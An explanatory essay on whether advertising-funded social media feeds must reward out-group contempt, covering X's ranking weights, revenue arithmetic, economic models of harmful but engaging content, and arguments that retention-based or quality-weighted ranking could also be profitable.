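# Advertising-funded feeds: whether engagement ranking can be replaced at a profit, and whether contempt for out-groups is unavoidable

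## How a feed is ranked and how it earns money

A social media feed is the stream of posts a user scrolls through after opening a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Most large services are free to use and funded by advertisers, and their software chooses and orders the posts separately for each user. Engagement is any recorded action by a user on a post, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Most large services now use engagement ranking, which orders a feed mainly by the predicted probability that the user will engage with each post. Many of them showed the newest posts first for years before switching.

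Critics blame this arrangement for much of the contempt people see online toward political and social opponents. Judging that claim requires knowing how a feed ranks posts and how a post's position earns money.

### From candidate pool to screen

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023 and most fully in August 2026. When a user opens the main "For You" feed, the software first gathers a pool of candidate posts, because it cannot score every post on the service. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the rest by matching posts from other accounts to the user's interests and past behaviour.

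Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's code handles a reply written by someone the viewer does not follow. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. A model then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like, answer or repost it, and the software combines them into one score. By default, it multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. Further filters, if X has switched them on, remove posts that the company's language model, Grok, has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the software assembles the timeline from the remaining posts and about twenty other modules. One of these modules is advertisements, which go in at fixed positions regardless of the ranking model's predictions.

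X (2026) describes much the same stages in the text it published with its code in May, though that release adds a module that places ads and tracks which posts are safe for brands to appear beside. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the August code, reports that the software selects 50 posts, shows 35 after the last checks, and may reorder them so that ads appear only next to posts it classes as brand-safe.

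### The value function

The score in the middle of this process is a weighted sum:

score = w₁·p(click) + w₂·p(comment) + w₃·p(share) + …

Each p is a probability the model predicts for this user and this post, and each w is a weight set by the company. The whole sum is the value function. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which reflect how much the platform thinks each reaction is worth.

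X's weights of August 2026 are an example of such judgments. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the same release, gives negative weights of −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

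X's software scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each user action by a weight, which is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, and adding the results. X's developers added a note to the code to explain this because many readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

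A change in a single weight can make two posts trade places. In 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5; by August 2026 it had cut that to 5, with likes still at 0.5 and reposts at 1. Take a photo of a newborn and a complaint about parking permits, with invented probabilities for one user:

| Post | p(like) | p(repost) | p(reply) | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
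| Newborn photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.44 | 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.27 |
| Parking complaint | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.59 | 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

Changing from the old reply weight to the new one moves the photo above the complaint. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 6. If the photo came from a stranger, the later 0.75 multiplier would lower its score to 0.20 and put the complaint first again.

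Changing the weights does not always change the feed much. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, and then swapped in the 2026 weights for replies and quotes. The old and new orders were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995. This was a simulation, and X's own feed may have shifted more. Posts ranked close together can also swap places while most of the ranking stays the same. X keeps adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by one user, Mick, in early December 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

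The basic sum has no term for what a post says. A sneer at the other party and a photo of a newborn get the same score if the model predicts the same reactions to both. But Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that a full ranking function often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments, and that most platforms give substantial weight to measures of quality. According to Antipov, X's filters include labels for insults and incitement to hatred. Predicted reactions can therefore raise a hostile post's ranking while filters reduce its reach, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

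### Four levels at which a company can "maximise"

The same paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four things people may mean when they say a company maximises something, such as engagement.

- Company goals are the figures that a whole firm or a large team answers for, such as revenue, daily active users, or how often people see posts that break the rules.
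- Holdout goals cover six to twelve months. A company keeps a random group of users, the holdout, on the old ranking, and a team takes credit for the difference between that group and everyone else. Twitter, for instance, kept 1% of its users on a newest-first feed from 2016.
- Launch tests usually run for a week or two and inform the decision to release one particular change. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, report the sort of result that counts here: a new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10%, and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52%.
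- Ranking weights are the w's in the value function.

Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. He says teams chase short-term engagement largely because it is easier to measure. This is an insider's account that outsiders cannot easily check, but Cunningham offers as one public sign that most publicly traded platforms report their number of active users every quarter, while he knows of none that reports total engagement.

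A company that aims for retention may still rank posts with a value function based mostly on predicted clicks and comments, for lack of anything better. Finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for doing it with fewer. The company also has a reason to want engagement itself, since one user's comment makes the service more worthwhile for the others.

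Facebook's ranking weights may therefore roughly maximise engagement without that being the company's goal. Evidence about a launch test is only a weak guide to what the company would choose if it could foresee the results two years ahead.

### The revenue identity

Advertising revenue breaks down into four factors:

revenue = users × time per user × ad impressions per unit of time × price per impression

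An ad impression is one showing of one advertisement to one user, and sellers usually price impressions by the thousand. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users who each spend half an hour a day on it, shows each user 60 ads per hour of use, and charges $5 per thousand impressions. It would sell 3 billion impressions and take in $15 million a day.

Ranking acts most directly on the first two factors. If people like what they find, more of them return and they stay longer. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) write in *Agentic AI* that watch time and session length convert directly into ad impressions, whereas a high rate of clicks per video does not.

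The third factor depends mostly on ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising. A company can raise ad load without changing how it ranks posts, though this may drive people away. Ranking also has some effect on the third factor. If ads sit at fixed positions among the posts, a user who spends five minutes reading one long quarrel passes fewer ads than a user who spends them flicking through twenty photos. And if ads may appear only beside brand-safe posts, a feed full of abuse could leave fewer places to put them.

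Ad prices depend on what advertisers expect to get for their money and on which posts appear near their ads. Cunningham lists advertisers among the groups that object to "sensitive" content, which he says includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. A ranking change that fills the feed with such posts could therefore lengthen visits while lowering the prices advertisers pay.

Because the factors multiply, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. If a calmer ranking reduced time per user by 2% and raised the price per impression by 3%, revenue would rise by about 0.9%. An experiment that reports only time spent cannot rule out such a gain. Small tests can also miss a calmer feed's effect on advertisers, who are unlikely to change their opinion of a whole service because 1% of its users saw that feed for two weeks.

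### Hostility, toxicity and polarization

Researchers measure "contempt" in at least three ways, and people often quote results about one of them as if they applied to the rest.

Out-group hostility is content that attacks or disparages people because they belong to another political or social group. An example is "People who vote for that party have never cared whether the children in this town can read." The sentence has no swear words and would be acceptable in a newspaper column, but its whole point is to disparage a group.

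A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how rude or abusive a text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has an influential definition of toxicity, which covers rude or unreasonable comments that would probably prompt others to quit the conversation. (Cunningham notes that this definition assumes rudeness drives users away, which is one of the points in dispute.) "Whoever designed this update is a complete idiot" should score high, although it attacks nobody's party, religion or race. An experiment that hid the most toxic posts might well remove this one and leave the remark about voters, so its result would be a poor guide to what happens when a platform shows less out-group hostility.

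Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers commonly ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. The gap describes readers' feelings rather than the content of posts. A civil news item, such as "The senate voted along party lines to close the rural clinics fund", could widen it among people who depend on those clinics. A reader might also scroll past a hundred insults without feeling any differently about the other party. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes in ranking can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but that the effects on polarization are seldom large enough for a typical experiment to detect. An experiment could therefore find no effect on polarization even if the amount of hostility people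 saw changed greatly.

### What "unavoidable" can mean

The claim that contempt is unavoidable on advertising-funded feeds may mean that any service that sells attention to advertisers ends up spreading contempt. A single lasting ad-funded service with little contempt on it would refute this version of the claim. The claim also depends on a link between advertising and the pursuit of engagement. Li and Gao mention a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a platform that maximises engagement tilts its feed toward filter bubbles that amplify misinformation. That result applies to platforms that already maximise engagement, and it leaves open whether advertising leads a company to do so.

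A weaker claim is that promoting contempt for out-groups is the most profitable choice today, given current prediction models, ad prices and user habits. If so, a company could avoid it by accepting a lower profit, and the question is how much lower. Another choice could become more profitable if companies could better predict what users value, or if advertisers would pay more to appear in calmer surroundings.

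Competition may also keep companies promoting contempt for out-groups. A company that stopped could lose users or advertisers to rivals that hadn't, even if the industry as a whole would earn just as much without contempt. A rule that bound every company would deal with that problem. But if contempt is more profitable for the whole industry, the same rule would reduce profits, and if advertising itself is the cause, someone other than advertisers would have to pay for feeds.

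Writers take three main positions. Some argue that advertising forces platforms to maximise engagement and so to reward contempt. Others argue that platforms could rank by better objectives and earn as much or more. A third group argues that contempt comes from users and the networks they form, and would persist if the ranking changed.

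## The case that advertising forces platforms to reward contempt

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal company documents in 2021. In the *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), written for a US Senate subcommittee, she said that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and public safety and consistently resolved them in favour of profit. The result, she wrote, was "a system that amplifies division, extremism, and polarization". She also tied the problem to ranking, saying that a company whose goal is more likes, reshares and comments is "going to continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content" (quoted in Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

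Haugen blames choices by Facebook's leaders, and she told the senators that the problems are solvable. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), instead call hate speech and misinformation "part and parcel of the business model based on digital ads". They argue that a company that sells ads needs people to stay for a long time, and that emotionally charged material such as hate speech and outrage is very effective at keeping them. They expect appeals to responsibility to fail ("no amount of jawboning will have the slightest impact") and want a tax that would push companies toward subscriptions.

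Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is Myanmar, where Facebook became the chief medium for organising violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The case shows how much damage hatred on a platform can do, but it is weaker evidence about advertising because, as they acknowledge, hate speech against the Rohingya was already commonplace in government-controlled media.

Economists who build models and run experiments have made more recent versions of this case. Rafael Jiménez-Durán of Bocconi University wrote in ProMarket in 2025 that a business built on getting people to see and click advertisements "naturally raises concerns" about engaging but harmful content. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, say outright that platforms have an incentive to amplify such content. They assume this rather than show it, since they define harmful content as content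 that lowers a user's well-being and lengthens the user's visits.

### The argument in four premises

1. Advertising revenue rises with attention.
2. Companies tune their ranking to whatever holds attention.
3. Hostility toward out-groups holds attention.
4. A company that seeks profit therefore shows more out-group hostility than its users, or society, would choose.

The first three premises explain why a company would show people hostile posts, but not why it would show too many. If people read hostile posts because they enjoy them, the company is giving its users what they want, and any complaint has to come from someone else. Supporting the fourth premise requires explaining how the same post can keep people on the service and leave them worse off.

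### How a post can harm users and still hold them

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, set out such a mechanism. Each user decides how much content to consume, q, and gets a net benefit of

u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

Here h is the share of harmful posts in the feed, a is the amount of advertising per unit of content, and w is the value of the user's time. Advertisements discourage use by taking up the user's time. People differ in how much they like the service, and each joins only if that liking plus the best available net benefit is above zero. The platform chooses h, and its profit is the price of advertising times the amount of advertising people see, minus its costs.

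The argument rests on two assumptions about u. The first is that harmful posts lower the benefit a user gets from any given amount of use, and H is the size of this loss. The second is that harmful posts raise the value of consuming a little more, and C is the size of this effect. When the second assumption holds, economists call harmful content and time complements. An example from the 2025 paper shows how the two assumptions can both hold for one person. A user dislikes coming across offensive posts but, after seeing one, cannot resist opening the comments and perhaps replying, so the post makes the visit longer as well as worse.

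The rest follows in a few steps.

- The user keeps going until a little more content is worth exactly what it costs in time.
- If the platform raises h slightly, a little more content becomes worth more than it costs, so the user continues. Consumption rises by C/S for each unit of h, where S is the speed at which extra content loses its appeal.
- The user's net benefit falls by H for each unit of h. The longer visit does not make up for this, because the user had already reached the point where a little more content was worth no more than it cost.

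More harmful content therefore raises use and lowers welfare whenever C and H are both positive. In this version, users make no mistake about how long to stay, but the platform decides what is in the feed.

A platform also has to count the people who leave. With N users, of whom f are on the verge of quitting for each unit of benefit lost, total use changes by

N × C/S − q × f × H

More harmful content gains the platform extra time from users who stay, but loses it all the time of users who leave. If the gain is larger than the loss, and advertising prices and costs barely change, the platform profits from more harmful content. In the basic model, a subscription removes this incentive because users will pay less for a worse service.

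Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, build on this framework and supply an explicit benefit function that allows a worked case. With invented values for its constants, a user who spends e hours a day gets

(2(1 − h) + 4h)e + (1 − h) − 5.5h − e²

An hour on a harmless feed is worth 2 points to a user, and an hour on a wholly harmful one is worth 4. Membership adds up to 1 point, harmful content does up to 5.5 points of lasting damage, and spending e hours on the feed subtracts e² points for the user's time. The user's best choice is then to spend 1 + h hours, where h is the share of the feed that is harmful. Banchio and colleagues call users "naive" if they ignore the lasting damage when deciding whether to join, and "rational" if they take it into account.

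| Harmful share of feed | Hours per day | Benefit as a naive user sees it | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.00 | −1.50 |

Raising the share of harmful posts from zero to 10% lengthens each visit by a tenth and cuts the true benefit by 22%. Users' total time on the platform still rises as long as fewer than about 9% of them leave.

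Suppose the platform has no rivals and 100 potential users. Rational users will accept a feed that is up to half harmful, at which point they gain nothing by staying. The platform can stop there and collect a total of 150 hours a day from all 100 users, or it can fill the feed with harmful posts, lose the rational users and collect 2 hours a day from each naive one. If 20 of the 100 are rational, the second plan brings in 160 hours, so the platform chooses it. If 40 are rational, it brings in only 120, so the platform stops at half. The two plans bring in the same hours when 25 are rational. Neither plan leaves any user better off than having no account, although a feed with no harmful posts would have given each user 2 points.

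This is why Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues warn against treating engagement as a measure of welfare. In the table, hours double while the true benefit falls from 2 points to below zero, so economists cannot safely assume, as they often do, that people who use something more get more out of it. Likewise, if people spend less time on a feed after someone removes the hostile posts, the drop alone does not show that they miss those posts.

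### Whether revenue follows attention

Banchio and colleagues note that advertising supplied 96.69% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. But revenue depends on ad prices and ad load as well as time spent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, cites estimates that Meta lost $10 billion in revenue after Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users. The loss came from less effective ads and didn't require people to spend less time on Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev also found that Facebook's ad load was about one ad for every eight posts and comments.

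Someone who holds the structural view can accept all this. Better targeting and a higher ad load make each hour of use more valuable to the company, which gives it more reason to increase use. In the 2024 model, if harmful posts make people want to stay, the platform can add advertisements until total use falls back to its old level, and earn more from the same amount of use.

A harder objection is that advertisers may pay less to appear beside abuse, and some have boycotted platforms over it. In their 2025 paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer with ad prices on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and many advertisers voiced concern. A thousand impressions cost $1.75 that year, $0.68 in 2023 and $2.23 in 2024. The researchers take these prices as a sign that advertisers react weakly, though they say the evidence is anecdotal. But a 61% fall is expensive while it lasts, and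 so much else changed at the company that neither the fall nor the recovery is, by itself, strong evidence of how advertisers respond to hostility.

### Whether companies rank for attention

Cunningham says platform leaders would give up some engagement for long-run retention, which counts against the second premise. If hostile posts win clicks this week but drive people away over the year, a company that values retention should want fewer of them. But Cunningham also reports that hate speech and partisan speech typically attract users, unlike low-quality content such as clickbait. Companies would therefore still have an incentive to promote such speech if they pursued retention instead of engagement. Cunningham attributes their restraint to pressure from advertisers, the press, regulators, app stores and their own staff.

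Companies also delete hostile posts, which seems odd if hostility is profitable. Jiménez-Durán raises this difficulty in Bocconi University's *toxicity threshold*, noting that SixDegrees.com, an early social network, already had rules much like today's in 1998, before any boycott or fine. One possible answer is in the online appendix to the 2024 paper, where Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski add the assumption that users like seeing rule-breakers punished. The platform then profits from removing some harmful posts, because visible enforcement pleases users, and from showing others, because they lengthen visits. Jiménez-Durán offers this explanation as a possibility for later research to confirm.

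The appendix also suggests that exposing users to more harmful posts costs a platform little compared with paying people to review millions of them a day. Its example is Germany, which had rarely fined Facebook over hateful content, and never more than 2 million euros.

### Whether hostility holds attention

Some of the most quoted support for the third premise comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. On a call with reporters on 15 November 2018 (transcript in Facebook 2018), he said that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the company prohibits, and that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines". He called this a "basic incentive problem" and said that cable news and tabloids have it too.

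If Zuckerberg is right, stricter rules alone will not help much. If a platform banned slurs, the posts that did best would be insults that stop just short of a slur, and if it banned those too, milder sneers would take their place. Zuckerberg's remedy was to distribute a post less the closer it came to breaking the rules, both in the News Feed and in recommendations of groups and pages.

The remark is credible because Zuckerberg had access to the data and the admission did not help the company. But he gave no figures, and he was describing sensational and provocative content in general, only some of which attacks an out-group. He also thought the company could change this, and predicted that his remedy would lead to less polarized discussion in which more people felt safe taking part.

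That prediction contains the main argument against the third premise. Jiménez-Durán grants that toxic speech makes some users less willing to talk to others, and that fewer conversations mean less money for the platform. He replies with an experiment in which he and his colleagues recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of them for six weeks. Hiding the posts cut that group's time on Facebook by about 9%. The extension chose which posts to hide by toxicity score, so the result supports a premise about rudeness more directly than one about out-groups.

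### Whether the result is more than people would choose

Users who are worse off can leave, and the company then loses the time they would have spent on its platform. The structural view therefore holds only if many of them stay anyway. Banchio and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have trouble controlling their use. In the worked case above, a platform with 60 naive users and 40 rational ones would stop at a half-harmful feed, so even a large group of rational users only partly protects the rest.

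Users may stay because they like what they see. Cunningham says platforms have often asked users directly about sensitive content and been disappointed by how positive the answers were. In the 2025 paper's survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then asked how much money people would want for a task that involved reading similar posts. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more if the post was hateful, but they wanted no more than usual if it was merely profane. They also rated the profane post as more entertaining than a milder version. The experiment therefore gives some support to the claim that users are shown more hateful posts than they would choose, but none to the same claim about profane posts.

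Another objection is that the harm is real but advertising is not its cause. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. Because that behaviour does not match what users want, the platform can still end up with long sessions that people get very little from. On this view, a service with no advertisements that ranked by engagement would go wrong as well. One reply, based on the 2024 model, is that better knowledge would not be enough. The platform in that model knows how much harmful content it is showing and shows it because it is profitable. Both accounts could be true of the same company, but only the first suggests that better measurement might fix the feed.

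The case that these feeds harm society does not depend on readers' regrets. Haugen told the Senate that people who never use Facebook suffer from the radicalization of people who do, and neither the company nor the reader has to compensate them.

Competition makes the word "forces" look too strong. Acemoglu and Johnson expect that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would do the same harm if they were separate companies with the same business model. Banchio and colleagues agree that competition does not help when most users are naive. But in their 2025 model of two rival platforms that earn their money from engagement, if neither has an advantage and enough users are rational, each tries to be less harmful than the other until both show no harmful content.

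The first three premises are empirical and may be true of some services but not others. The fourth is partly a deduction. It holds if three empirical conditions are met: hostile posts add more time on a service than is lost when users leave, advertisers do not pay enough extra for a calmer feed, and the posts leave readers or other people worse off. How much hostility a society should accept in exchange for free speech and free services is a value judgement.

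## The case that better objectives can also pay

Jonathan Stray, who studies ranking at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ravi Iyer, who spent about four and a half years at Meta before moving to the University of Southern California, helped write the workshop paper led by Tom Cunningham. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Stray said that one of the paper's goals was to document changes that are good for users and also bring more of them back. He said companies may be willing to do the right thing in these cases but not know that it would help their business.

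The argument is that companies care most about retention, that engagement is a convenient but flawed predictor of it, and that today's rankings therefore miss changes that would benefit both users and companies. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report that Stray and Iyer also worked on, accepts that short-term gains in clicks, likes and views, over a week or a quarter, are good for companies that sell ads.

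### Retention as the goal

When a user leaves, the company loses every ad impression they would have seen in later years, so it can tolerate somewhat shorter visits if they keep people from leaving. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, also supports pursuing retention because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. According to Cunningham, who has worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, company leaders would even accept fewer daily users now if they were confident of having more later.

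Most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, as Cunningham points out, so a company that raises both could be pursuing either. Retention may also be only one of a company's main goals. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's recommender has two key metrics, retention and time spent.

### Why engagement is a flawed predictor

Engagement predicts retention to some extent, since people with engagement-ranked feeds come back more than people with newest-first feeds. Stray adds that anyone who returns to a service for months or years probably gets something out of it.

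But a click records a first impression. Cunningham compares ranking by clicks to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that have no flavor. First impressions are good enough for judging jokes and pictures, but not factual claims. A dishonest publisher can pick the most clickable of all possible headlines, while an honest one must pick from those that are true, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than average.

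Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that long comments and bookmarks predict retention better than quick reactions do. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) supports this with data on which behaviour comes before a lasting rise in a person's use of a service. For several shallow signals, the correlation with that rise reversed once the researchers controlled for how much content the person had seen, while saving items remained positively correlated with it. These are correlations, and people who save things may differ from others in ways that also make them stay.

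The obvious alternative is to predict retention itself, but a user who comes back tomorrow has seen many posts today, and nobody can observe which of them made the difference. Cunningham therefore treats a post's effect on retention as something to estimate from other scores. Suppose that a is the correlation between predicted engagement and this effect, b is the correlation between a quality score and the effect, and c is the correlation between engagement and quality. If all the scores have the same spread and follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate uses these weights:

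weight on engagement = (a − bc) / (1 − c²)

weight on quality = (b − ac) / (1 − c²)

With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = −0.2, engagement gets a weight of 0.58 and quality 0.42. Because c is negative, quality gets more weight than it would if the two scores were unrelated. A company that ranked by engagement alone would lose some retention.

### The frontier

Imagine a graph with a company's profit on one axis and freedom from out-group hostility on the other. Each possible ranking is a point on it. A ranking is on the frontier if no other available ranking does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. Here are four rankings with invented figures:

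| Ranking | Yearly profit | Hostile posts per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Current | $100 million | 8 |
| A | $105 million | 9 |
| B | $103 million | 6 |
| C | $97 million | 3 |

A, B and C are on the frontier. The current ranking is inside it, because switching to B would raise profit by $3 million and remove a quarter of the hostile posts. Critics who say that every reduction in hostility must cost the company money are assuming that the current ranking is already on the frontier. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a paper from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, rejects that assumption on the basis of an experiment that altered people's feeds on three platforms.

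The example also shows the argument's limits. A company that discovered all four rankings and cared only about profit would choose A, which has more hostile posts than the current feed. Moving from A to B would then cost it $2 million. A company inside the frontier can improve on both measures, but pursuing profit won't necessarily lead it to do so.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how even a well-meaning company could end up with a poor ranking. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

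In their model, a user goes through posts one at a time, and two selves share control:

- The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post it wants, and gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each post it wants another with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and further posts are worth nothing to it.
- The impulsive self reacts faster. Each post hooks it with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. The reflective self can end the visit only after a post that fails to hook the impulsive self.

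A visit therefore has two phases. The user sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average before the reflective self has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) before managing to leave. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

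Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten posts and gains one point from each, and every post after that costs a point. The company then changes the feed so that more posts hook the impulsive self:

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts wanted | Posts not wanted | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
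| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | user stays away | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.92 a visit would last 21.5 posts and leave the user 1.5 points worse off, so the user doesn't visit. A company that watches only session length sees it nearly double and then drop to zero. The longest session this user will accept is 20 posts, when a visit is worth exactly zero to them. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove in general that if only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. They note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

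Sessions can also lengthen because the feed has improved. If the company kept p at zero and raised q to about 0.947 by making its posts interesting for longer, the user would again see 19 posts but gain 19 points instead of 1. The company cannot distinguish these two feeds by session length alone.

More engagement can mean less benefit to the user even when nobody acts on impulse. If q rose to 0.95 while v fell to 1.3, the user would see 20 posts and gain only 6 points, compared with 10 points from 10 posts before. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Posts that are hard to resist aren't always harmful, since they may also be more enjoyable. If v rose steadily from 2 toward 3 as p rose from 0 toward 1, the user's benefit would peak at about 12 posts a visit and fall to zero at nearly 30.

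*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* also suggests ways to tell whether people are using a feed on impulse. One is to track the number of users along with session length. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the feed is probably relying on impulse. Another is to insert suggested breaks, since users who still want more posts will carry on afterward, while those who were scrolling on impulse will tend to leave.

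Retention is a better goal than time spent because, in the model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit but the reflective self decides whether to return. Still, an ad-funded company in the model has only part of the incentive it would need to change. Cutting p from 0.92 to 0.9 wins back a lost user and benefits both sides. Cutting it further, to 0.5, gives the user eight more points but costs the company eight posts' worth of advertising per visit, which it recovers only if happier users visit more often or fewer leave.

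The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) does the same, defining its goal by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Cunningham reports that hard-headed engineers often disagree because they think that engagement shows what people want and that judging quality for them is paternalistic. Iyer answers by distinguishing what people want from what they "want to want", which a company can learn by asking them.

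### Why companies would leave money on the table

One objection is that profit-seeking companies would already have adopted better objectives if they paid. Stray replies that they partly have, and that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. This weakens his case somewhat, because companies may already have made the easiest improvements. Iyer responds that engagement terms still dominate ranking and that much remains to be done. Stray's second explanation is that companies keep their results secret from each other, and smaller ones can't afford to run the experiments themselves.

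Short tests are probably a bigger obstacle. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout for longer than a quarter. A team that cuts annoying notifications may see daily use dip and abandon the idea, even though it could have improved retention over several months. When Facebook removed quality scores from some users' ranking, their activity rose at first but was lower after two years. Iyer says it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a gain that far off, especially an uncertain one.

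Cunningham adds that engineers know how to predict engagement and can check whether they succeeded, while quality is open-ended and politically risky. He writes that in 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences.

These obstacles make it plausible that a company could stay inside the frontier for years, and they suggest that it may not reach the frontier without outside help. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require holdouts of at least 12 months, with independent audits and published results, which would be unnecessary if the prospect of profit were enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that innovation in feeds looks most promising on services that do not depend on ordinary advertising. It attributes this largely to ad-funded companies tying bonuses and promotions to engagement, a practice they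 could end without giving up advertising.

### Users who never quit

Concern for retention gives a company a reason to keep users happy only if unhappy users leave. Cooper and Arnao, who work at the same institute, argue that many stay because their friends are on the dominant service and they fear missing out. Suppose that staying away would leave the user in the table 5 points worse off. That user would then put up with 15 unwanted posts per visit instead of 10, and the longest tolerable session would grow from 20 posts to 25 without any drop in the company's retention figures.

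People can also start a visit without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors mention videos that friends share through other apps, which users see before their reflective selves can refuse.

People who resent a feed may visit less often long before they close their accounts, and a company can measure that decline. Cooper and Arnao believe that engagement ranking drives some people off social media altogether because the available services are so alike. A service with a different feed might win those people over, though it would first have to overcome their reluctance to join one their friends don't use. Cooper and Arnao, however, think that regulation or stronger competition policy is needed.

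### Whether retention would reduce contempt

A company that pursues retention has a reason to show less clickbait, because clickbait disappoints readers, but contempt for an out-group may not. On reflection, a reader may still want ten posts a day about how stupid the other party is. All ten would count as benefits in the model, which has no term for the people they attack.

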